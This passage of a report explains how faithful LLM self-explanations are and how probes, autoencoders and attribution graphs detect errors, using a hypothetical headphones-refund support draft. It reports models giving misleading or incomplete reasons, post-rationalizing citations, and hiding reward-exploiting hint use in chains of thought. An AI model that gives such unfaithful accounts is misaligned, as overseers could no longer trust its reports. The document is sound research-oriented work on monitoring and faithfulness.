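| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 gave one misleading explanation in a dilemma about a car. It chose to continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the groups, it chose to swerve into the men, even though that principle implied continuing straight.

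Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The substitutes were nearly as useful. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge. Even if they are right, most of the benefit seems to come from information that another capable model could infer from the case and the answer.

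Another part of the gain comes from predictors making one error less often. Without explanations, they often expected the answer to change when it did not, and explanations reduced this error by roughly a third to a half. The stronger predictors gained less, about 5 points of accuracy compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to changed versions of yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without GPT-4's explanations to 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If support agents responded the same way, they could become more willing to send a draft without getting much better at judging it.

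The gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Some of it may come from volunteers seeing the questions a second time, since the explanations appeared only in the second phase. In the same study, language models acting as judges gained much more, about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. Their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so Mayne and colleagues' results may not carry over to people.

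The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a criterion they can apply to the new question. One volunteer learned from an explanation that American schools give free or cheap lunches only to eligible students, and correctly inferred how the model would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Others got no help because the new question changed a condition that the explanation did not cover. A persuasive detail could also mislead volunteers. An explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs led one volunteer to a wrong prediction about police officers.

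*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared stated reasons with attribution scores put into words. Three open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy |
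|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten by a model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The single word was nearly useless. The rewritten evidence was more fluent than the template but lost most of the benefit. For a support tool, this favours quoting the sentence from the help article over having a model paraphrase it.

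These studies reached different results on chains of thought. In the June study, they were far better than reasons given later. In the January study, judges found the two about equally useful, and in Mayne and colleagues' tests, short explanations beat the chains. Differences in the questions may explain some of this. Mayne and colleagues changed one or two facts in a case, so a stated criterion could still apply. The June follow-ups asked a different question about the same passage, and the reason for one answer may have little bearing on another. A support case where the customer's box is unopened instead of opened is closer to Mayne and colleagues' tests.

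Much of the chains' value also carried over to predicting other models' answers. Llama's chains added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 when it predicted those of the other two models. The chains evidently contained a good deal of information about the passage and the task.

### Good predictions from an incomplete reason

A model's stated reason can predict most of its answers and still omit a cause. Suppose the store's model offers refunds within 30 days of delivery, and also whenever a customer claims that a colleague promised one. It always gives the reason "within the 30-day period". An engineer writes 100 changed versions of a case in which the customer made such a claim. In 95 of them, she changes the product or slightly changes the delivery date. In the other five, she removes the claim and moves the delivery date back to 40 days ago.

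That last change would be easy to predict from the stated reason, so it would not reveal the omission.

A reader given the reason would predict the draft correctly in all 100 versions. If a reader got 70 right without it, NSG would be (1 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 1, a perfect score.

The omission appears only when she keeps the customer's claim and moves the delivery back to 40 days. Someone reading the reason would now expect a refusal, but the model offers a refund. A hint test on the same claim would score the reason 0 because the reason leaves out the colleague. Both scores are correct. NSG averages over the changes the researchers try, so a cause that rarely varies hardly affects it. The hint test covers one cause and doesn't measure how informative the reason is about everything else.

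A model can leave out helpful influences as well as harmful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model could similarly base a draft on a useful line from an old ticket and never mention it.

### Training models to give faithful reasons

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that training a model to answer correctly made its reasons only modestly more faithful, and the improvement soon levelled off. When models learned through training to exploit hints for a higher score, this appeared in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

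Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward faithful reasons directly. Their method has four main steps:

1. The model answers a question with a cue in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion, and answers it again without the cue.
2. A second model reads the first chain and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its chain to state how the cue affected the answer.
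4. Training makes chains that allow correct predictions more likely and misleading ones less likely.

The method also discourages chains that blame a cue for an answer it did not influence. The researchers therefore score a balance of two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

On logic questions, training raised this score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. It worked better than describing the test to the model or giving it more time to reason. On questions changed in ordinary ways, without planted cues, predictions became only about 2 points more accurate. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that count against an answer. Passage B counts against the refund in this way, so a store could not assume that this training would make the model mention it in its reasons.

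The training also doesn't stop a model from following a cue. A model might still offer the refund because of the customer's claim about a colleague, but its chain of thought would be more likely to include that claim. This would help a support agent who can see the chain. If the interface hides the chain, the store would also have to check whether the summary or visible reason became more faithful.

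*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a method that needs no training. If the explanation doesn't credit a hint, the software removes the hint and runs the model again. The method scores a perfect 1 on the hint test by design, provided that a second model correctly detects whether the explanation credits the hint. Applying the same rule to help articles could do harm. The reason given for the headphones draft doesn't mention passage B, so the software would remove that passage, including the exception the model needed.

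### What the headphones reason should contain

A useful stated reason gives the support agent something to check against the policy. The reasons in this table are invented.

| Stated reason | What it does with the exception |
|---|---|
| "The customer is within the 30-day return period (passage A)." | Hides it. The dates are right, and the condition "unused" is missing. |
| "Passage A allows 30 days for unused items, and I treated the opened headphones as unused." | Exposes the doubtful assumption. |
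| "Passage A applies because no other passage covers opened headphones." | Makes a claim that passage B disproves. |
| "Passage B gives opened audio products 14 days, and delivery was 20 days ago." | States the exception and contradicts the draft. |

A general request for reasons tends to produce reasons that defend the draft, because the model has already written it. The software could instead prompt the model to state which condition each passage sets and whether the customer meets it. If the model does this before drafting, an exception can also change the draft. The request should limit the answer to about 30 words. The model may still apply the conditions incorrectly.

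To test the stated reason, the engineer should then edit the customer's message and run the drafting model again. If she only asks the model "What if the box were unopened?", she gets another stated reason, which may not match what the model would do. The table compares the store's policy with what a reader would predict from the reason "within the 30-day return period".

| Customer's situation | Store's policy | Prediction from the stated reason |
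|---|---|---|
| Opened, delivered 20 days ago (the real case) | No refund | Refund |
| Unopened, delivered 20 days ago | Refund | Refund |
| Opened, delivered 10 days ago | Refund | Refund |
| Opened, delivered 40 days ago | No refund | No refund |

If the model's drafts matched the last column in every row, the stated reason would be a good guide to the model's behaviour, but the behaviour would be wrong. The first two rows would show this because the policy gives different answers depending on whether the customer had opened the box, while the drafts stay the same, so opening the box evidently made no difference to the refund offer.

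To test a stated reason, the engineer has to change the fact it depends on. If the model had written that it treated the opened headphones as unused, changing the message to say the box was unopened wouldn't test that reason, because the model would offer a refund again. The engineer would need to add that the customer had worn the headphones for a week. If the stated reason is right, the model should then refuse the refund.

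Changing the box to unopened is also a useful test after an engineer revises the instructions to fix a problem. Suppose the new draft refuses the refund, and the stated reason is "passage B gives opened audio products 14 days". With an unopened box, the draft should offer the refund. If it still refuses in most of, say, 20 runs, the opened box did not determine the refusal, and the store would be turning away customers who are entitled to a refund under passage A.

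## Reading the model's internal activity

Anything that influenced a draft must be present in the model's internal activity, even if the model's stated reason omits it. A company with full access to its drafting model can search this activity for patterns that usually accompany errors, which takes milliseconds. It can also try to reconstruct the computation behind a draft, which reveals more but can take hours.

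### Probes that flag likely errors

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as likely error, from a model's internal activity. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers:

1. A language model answers thousands of factual questions in detail.
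2. A second model with web search checks each name, date or similar item and labels it as supported or unsupported.
3. The researchers record the first model's activity at every token and fit weights that separate unsupported items from the rest.

The simplest version of the finished probe is one line of arithmetic:

probability that a token belongs to an invented item = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of several thousand numbers that one of the model's last layers produces for the token. The probe multiplies each number by the corresponding learned weight in w, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Since the model computes h anyway, the software can score each token as the draft appears, with almost no extra computation.

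With Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, this probe caught 65% of invented items at a threshold where it also flagged 10% of genuine ones. A more elaborate version, which also trains small additions to the model, caught 72%. These additions can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues tested penalties that limit those changes. They still consider the method too unreliable for production. Some errors may come from the labels, since a human checker agreed with only 84% of the labels in a sample of 50.

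This probe might not flag the headphones draft. The 30-day period appears in the store's policy, so it is not made up, and Obeso and colleagues did not design their method to find contradictions between a reply and the text supplied to the model.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) study whether a reply is supported by the passages, a problem closer to support work. They give the passages, the question and the finished reply to a separate open model and use a probe to read that model's activity, so the drafting model can be a closed commercial one. A check takes 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-center chip, depending on the size of the open model.

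Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 replies in which people had marked unsupported statements. They report its accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad reply gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probe reached 0.88 to 0.89. When they asked the same reading models whether a reply contained anything unsupported, the AUC was only 0.42 to 0.73. They tried only one wording of that question, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. On conversations from another dataset, the probe's AUC fell to between 0.68 and 0.80, so it may also be less accurate on support chats.

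Google already uses probes in production with its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every request. A combined system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest, about 8% of cases, to a language model. This system made fewer errors than either method alone, although the difference was within a wide margin of error. A support tool could use the same arrangement to decide which drafts need a slower check against the passages.

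Long inputs were the main difficulty. Probes trained on short requests often failed on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text dilutes a signal from a few tokens. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text. A support conversation with several help articles is also a long input, and a single wrong number may be the only error in the reply.

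Probes also depend on the model they read. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes another misuse probe and notes that the probe works with one particular model and needs access to that model's activity. A store with such a probe would probably have to retrain it whenever the vendor replaced the drafting model. A probe that reads a separate model avoids this, because the store can keep using that model.

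### What a flag is worth when most drafts are right

Suppose that a store's model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 80 are wrong. A probe catches 80% of the wrong drafts and falsely flags 10% of the right ones. (These figures are invented, and the probe is somewhat better than those of Obeso and colleagues.)

| | Wrong drafts | Right drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64 | 92 | 156 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 828 | 844 |
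| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Of the probe's 156 flags, 64 (41%) are correct. It also misses 16 wrong drafts. Most flags are false because right drafts far outnumber wrong ones. If only 20 drafts in 1,000 were wrong, the same probe would raise 114 flags, of which 16 (14%) would be correct. Improving the drafting model therefore makes each flag less reliable, even if the probe stays the same.

Real probes have the same problem. A common measure called F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught, with 1 as a perfect score. The invented probe scores 0.54. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe scored 0.76 on their whole test set, where 35% of the replies contained unsupported statements, but only 0.40 on replies from the two models with error rates near 10%. Averaging the probe's score with that of a second detector, which looks for unsupported phrases, raised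 F1 on those replies to between 0.56 and 0.58. A company would also have to use its own drafts to set the threshold for a flag.

Flags can be useful even when most are false. Under the earlier scoring, a right draft earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 5 and a handwritten reply earns 0.6. A support agent who sent all 1,000 drafts would average 0.52 points per reply. If she rewrote every flagged draft and sent the others, she would average 0.84. She loses 0.4 points for each false flag but gains 5.6 for each correct one. This assumes she never starts ignoring the flags.

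Probes that score individual items can raise far more false alarms per draft. Suppose a correct reply contains five items, such as dates, amounts and names, and the probe has a 10% chance of falsely flagging each one. If the false flags are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The software would need a much stricter threshold to flag fewer correct replies, but it would then miss more errors.

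### Why a flag does not explain the error

A flag prompts the support agent to check the draft, and a token-level probe can also highlight a suspicious number. Neither shows her that passage B sets a 14-day limit or that the model overlooked it. The probe only detects activity similar to what often accompanied errors in its training examples.

The activity that a probe detects may not cause the model's errors. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) built probes for seven small, mostly older models, then pushed each model's activity along the direction its probe used to separate right answers from wrong ones. They tried six strengths of push in each model, and none corrected any wrong answers. The probes may have picked up a side effect of errors, or the intervention may have been too crude, since it changed only one layer at one position.

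The accurate label for a flag is therefore "Check this reply" or "Check this date". A label such as "The model was unsure about the return period" would overstate what the probe can show.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated answers

Companies can also estimate the risk of error without reading internal activity. The method that requires the least computation uses the probabilities of the draft's tokens. In Roy and colleagues' tests on trivia questions, this method worked better than a probe when applied to the larger models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.75 with token probabilities and 0.67 with the probe.

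Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that the better method depends on the length of the answer. On short trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens had an AUC of 0.94, slightly ahead of the simple probe's 0.92. On long medical answers, the measure's AUC fell to 0.67 and the probe's to 0.86. A model can phrase the same fact in many ways in a long answer, so a low token probability may reflect a choice of wording rather than uncertainty about the fact. Support replies are usually between these lengths, and neither team tested them.

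Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the results with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Newer models have since replaced many of these, and the questions were deliberately unusual,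 with some impossible to answer without having been at a particular place. But the wide range of scores shows that a company has to test its own model's confidence before displaying it.

A small model's stated confidence can be almost useless for judging whether its answer is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that the wording of the request also affects stated confidence.

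*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with stated confidence in a model that forecasts events. Both ranked answers equally well by how likely they were to be right, with an AUC of about 0.76, but the stated confidence was too high. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right only 44% of the time. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of right answers was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. If this holds for support drafts, asking the model for its confidence would be good enough for deciding which drafts to check first, but showing that percentage to the support agent would be misleading.

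The software can also draft several replies and check whether they agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. Agreement correlated only weakly with correctness. On the science questions, GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, that answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate.

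Comparing repeated answers reveals only inconsistency, so it misses errors that a model makes consistently. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a measure of disagreement among five answers to questions about common misconceptions had an AUC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. In the headphones example, the model gave "30" a probability of 0.70 and "14" a probability of 0.25. Ten drafts would probably include a few with the shorter period, which would be a useful warning. If the probability of "30" were 0.99, all ten would probably give the same wrong answer, and the store would have paid for nine extra drafts without getting a warning.

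### Splitting activity into readable features

Researchers must decide in advance what to look for when they build a probe. A sparse autoencoder instead divides a model's activity into many separate patterns that people can try to interpret afterwards.

Researchers developed the method because individual neurons, the units inside a layer that each produce one number per token, were hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as the most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation was that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they mix several concepts in the same neuron.

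A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and store the activity, h, at one layer.
2. They train a second network to convert each h into a much longer list, f, in which almost every entry is zero, and then to rebuild h from f.
3. For each entry in f, called a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most and describes what they have in common.

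The training minimizes the sum of two terms:

loss = (squared difference between h and the rebuilt h) + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. The researchers choose λ to balance the two. The entries of f are never negative, so the second term pushes most of them to zero.

In the headphones case, the active features might include "time limits", "returning goods" and "opened packaging" (invented labels). If "opened packaging" were active and its label were right, the engineer would know that the model had represented that detail. She would still have to turn the feature off and rerun the model to find out whether it affected the refund offer. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well on the usual measures, so good scores don't show that the labels describe anything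 the model has learned.

### Tracing a computation with an attribution graph

An attribution graph connects features to show how a model may have got from one particular input to its next token. Anthropic's 2025 method works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers train a readable substitute for part of the model. It consists of features that together predict what the original neurons would output.
2. They run it on one prompt and list the active features. Anything the substitute fails to reproduce goes into the graph as an error.
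3. They calculate how much each feature directly raised or lowered each later feature and each candidate for the next token. These effects are the arrows of the graph.
4. They remove the weak arrows and group features with similar meanings, until a person can follow the rest.
5. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's sum of 36 and 59 shows the features on the two paths. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for the last digits 6 and 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths favoured 95. The model described carrying a 1, but nothing in the graph resembled that step.

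The final step tests whether an attribution graph is accurate rather than just plausible. Replacing Texas with California was one such test. These tests can confirm only the parts of the graph that researchers check.

Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those may show only part of the computation. Prompts of a few dozen words already took hours to analyze, and the input for a support draft, with its instructions, conversation and help articles, can be a hundred times longer.

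The original graphs could show what information moved from passage A to the draft, but they took the model's attention weights as given. They therefore could not show why the model attended to A more than to B, which is what the headphones store needs to know. A company would also have to train the readable substitute for its own drafting model before it could draw any graphs.

### The return to single neurons

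Several research teams argued in 2026 that reading a model's internal activity may not require a second network. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. They built a method that traces computations through the model's own neurons, which avoids training a substitute network and the errors it introduces.

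In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay he presents as a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for mixed neurons and can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others then measured neurons' properties in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) and found that neurons are sparse, can be described briefly and behave predictably.

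Part of the earlier confusion came from looking only at what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

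An explanation can be long even when each neuron in it is readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to that fact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the same family, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. An engineer who wanted to explain "30 days" would therefore have more neurons to read if the drafting model were larger.

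The practical results so far concern researchers more than support staff. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons as ready-made detectors of harmful text. The neurons worked better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models trained to have them. A trained probe therefore still looks like the better choice for live flags, while neurons may help an engineer investigate a recurring error.

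### How one model decides to cite a document

Internal activity can also show how a model chooses its citations. van Dort and Heuss used a technique called activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts matter. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B:

1. The model answers a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with a document that says Kampala is the capital of Uganda. It tends to add a citation.
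2. It answers the same question with an irrelevant document. It tends to end the sentence without a citation.
3. The researchers rerun the second case but replace one piece of the activity, such as the output of one attention head, with the corresponding piece from the first.
4. They measure how far this moves the model towards adding a citation.

For each run, they subtract the model's score for a full stop from its score for the bracket that opens a citation. They then calculate the share of the original difference that the patch restores:

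restored share = (patched run − irrelevant run) / (relevant run − irrelevant run)

Suppose this difference in scores is 3 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If a patch raises the −2 to 1, it restores (1 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 60% of the effect. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, putting activity from the run with the irrelevant document into the run with the relevant one, to find parts that are necessary for the citation.

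No single part of the model controlled the decision. Restoring one attention head typically recovered 10% to 30% of the effect, but corrupting one particular head in the middle layers removed more than 60%. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model makes several checks and cites the document only if all of them succeed.

One of these checks is a shallow comparison of names. An early layer processes the name "Uganda" in the document, and later activity at the same name in the question marks it as a match. Replacing the activity at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording was identical in both runs. Activity at the answer was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect a faithful citation to get its information there. The model may therefore choose a citation partly by matching names, in a process that runs alongside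 the one that produces the answer. Post-rationalization could arise this way.

The researchers then used the parts they had found to change the model's behaviour. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening the parts that citations depend on removed nine of 13 unjustified citations. On questions that require several documents, however, strengthening raised the share of fully correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%. This is good evidence that the parts affect citation, but changing them doesn't make the citations faithful, because a model that cites more often may only be matching names more readily.

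The study covers one small model and short factual questions, and it does not trace how the model produces its answers. A matching check would help little in the headphones example, because passages A and B both concern returns. The names of the attention heads would be useless to a support agent, but the finding gives the store a reason to test its own citations by planting words or removing passages.

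### Turning activity into words

Interpreting a list of features or attention heads takes an expert, so some researchers try to translate internal activity directly into words. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called the J-lens. It estimates how a small change in the activity at one layer would alter the model's final layer, averaged over many texts. It then converts the activity into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The top-scoring words indicate what the activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

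For the headphones draft, the list might contain "days", "refund" and "policy". The support agent would learn little from these words, since they don't form a statement and the draft already contains similar ones. "Opened" would be more informative if the draft never mentioned the box, but she would still have to guess what role the word played.

Wang and colleagues use the words as input to a classifier that predicts whether a chain of thought is faithful. They tested it on five existing datasets of chains labeled faithful or unfaithful. Its average accuracy was about 0.75 with one model and 0.74 with another, compared with 0.66 and 0.64 for the strongest alternatives and 0.5 for guessing. The activity stayed closer to words about the question's context in faithful chains, while in unfaithful ones these words faded early and were replaced by words associated with explaining and reporting.

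These results show that the words contain some information about faithfulness, but not that any particular word correctly describes what the model was doing. The classifier still gets about a quarter of cases wrong.

Other methods produce whole sentences, which a support agent could read much more easily but which are harder to check. With the method that Šekrst and Geld examined, for example, the sentence "The model is applying the general return rule" might pass the reconstruction test even if the activity it describes had no effect on the refund offer. An engineer would have to change that activity and see whether the draft changed before concluding that the activity affected the offer.

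Models can sometimes report on their own activity too. An October 2025 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of its interpretability research, found evidence of this. The researchers planted a known concept in a model's activity and asked whether it detected anything, so they could check its report against what they had planted. Even the best model usually failed to detect the concept. A support tool cannot rely on such reports, especially since explaining a refund offer is much harder than detecting a planted concept.

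### Building readable steps into the system

Developers can design a model to pass through steps that people can read, instead of interpreting it after training. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Researchers developed this design mainly for tasks such as identifying birds in photographs, where a model might estimate wing colour and beak shape before it names the species.

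People can check each concept against human labels, or change one by hand and see whether the answer changes accordingly. The concepts give a stronger guarantee than a stated reason, because the answer has to depend on them. The guarantee weakens if the model uses the exact scores to pass on other information. For instance, scores of 0.73 and 0.78 for "opened" could stand for two different kinds of product.

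The design suits a refund decision better than a whole reply, because a few concepts can determine whether the customer gets a refund but not every word of a polite message. A model that writes free text therefore needs another channel for everything the concepts don't cover, and information about the decision can leak through that channel too.

A support tool can apply the same idea without a special model. In the headphones case, a language model could fill in two fields from the conversation, and the order system could supply a third:

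| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Audio equipment | Language model |
| Box | Opened | Language model |
| Time since delivery | 20 days | Order system |

Ordinary code, like the business rules in Wu and colleagues' system, would then apply the 14-day limit and return "no refund". The drafting model would base the reply on that decision, and a final check would confirm that the text did not offer a refund. The three fields would faithfully explain the decision because the code uses nothing else. As with those business rules, the support agent would still have to check the "Box" field against the customer's message. This design also works only for policies the company has turned into rules.

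### Which results could appear beside a draft

A store that uses a closed commercial model can run a probe on a separate reader model, ask the drafting model for a confidence rating, compare repeated drafts, or use rules to make a decision before the model drafts a reply. The other methods in the table require access to the drafting model's internal activity.

| Method | When the result is ready | How faithful it is | What a support agent could read |
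|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the drafting model | As the draft appears | Predicts errors without identifying their cause | "Check this date" |
| Probe on a separate reader | Within about 0.2 seconds of the draft | Judges the text, not how the model produced it | "Check this reply" |
| Stated confidence | With the draft or just after it | Varies greatly between models | A percentage, often too high |
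| Repeated drafts | After several drafts, which can run in parallel | Shows how much the output varies, but misses consistent errors | "Other drafts gave 14 days" |
| Attribution graph | After hours of expert work | Strong where experiments on the model confirm it | Only an expert's summary |
| Activation patching | After many runs and expert analysis | Strong for the parts tested | Only an expert's summary |
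| Activity turned into words | Quickly, once researchers have built the tool | Uncertain for any single word or sentence | Words or sentences that may mislead |
| Named fields and rules | Before the draft | Exact for the rule, but not for how the model filled in the fields | "Audio, opened, delivered 20 days ago: no refund" |

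## Choosing what support agents see

A support tool could display a citation, an attribution score, a stated reason and an error flag for every draft. But an agent in a live chat has time for about 36 words of explanation at most, so the company has to choose which of these to show. Showing more can also do harm, because some explanations make people more willing to accept wrong answers.

### Explanations and sources compared

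*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with 308 American adults recruited online. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance. Each response was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three clickable sources. Everyone saw each of the eight combinations once. An explanation was a paragraph of supporting details, much like a model's stated reason for a draft.

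The table shows how many participants gave the correct answer.

| What Theta showed | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations alone made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose from 67.2% to 78.2% when it was right and fell from 21.8% to 17.2% when it was wrong. Sources alone raised accuracy in both cases. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave only an answer, compared with 27.6% if it added an explanation.

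Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants found the right answer in 30.3% of cases with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% with a consistent one. The researchers had not planted these contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, people seem able to use a contradiction when they can see both conflicting statements. The headphones draft does not contradict itself, but the software could show the 14-day rule next to the 30-day offer.

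### What a missed error has to cost

Suppose a store's model writes 100 drafts, 90 of them right, and support agents accept right drafts and reject wrong ones as often as the participants answered correctly.

| Shown with the draft | Right drafts accepted, out of 90 | Wrong drafts caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 70.4 | 1.7 |
| Sources | 66.1 | 3.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 71.9 | 2.3 |

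Explanations lead to about 4.3 more correct acceptances than sources, while sources catch about 1.5 more errors. Sources are therefore the better choice once accepting an error costs more than about three times as much as rejecting a good draft. The threshold rises as the model improves:

break-even cost ratio = (share of right drafts × 4.8) / (share of wrong drafts × 14.6)

The two numbers are percentage-point differences between explanations and sources. The ratio is about 6 if 95% of drafts are right and about 16 if 98% are.

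Under the scoring used earlier, accepting a wrong draft loses 5.6 points compared with rewriting it, 14 times the 0.4 points lost by rejecting a good one. With these penalties, showing sources would score better than showing explanations until almost 98% of drafts were right.

A company can also show both sources and explanations. In the experiment, the combination did at least as well as explanations alone in both columns, so the remaining choice is whether to add an explanation to the sources. If 90 of every 100 drafts are right, adding one leads agents to accept 5.9 more right drafts and 0.9 more wrong ones. Sources alone would then be better only if accepting a wrong draft were more than about 6.7 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

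These thresholds are rough. Each percentage comes from 308 answers, so the 4.8-point advantage of explanations on right answers could be due to chance. The 14.6-point advantage of sources on wrong answers is too large to be due to chance. If explanations had no real advantage on right answers, sources would be better at any cost ratio.

Quiz questions are also a poor substitute for support work. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so participants knew little that could help them judge an explanation. Support agents usually know some of the policy and can look up the order. Theta's wrong answers were also more believable than its right ones, even without explanations. Theta was wrong half the time, and people who see 90 good drafts for every 10 bad ones may check less than the participants did.

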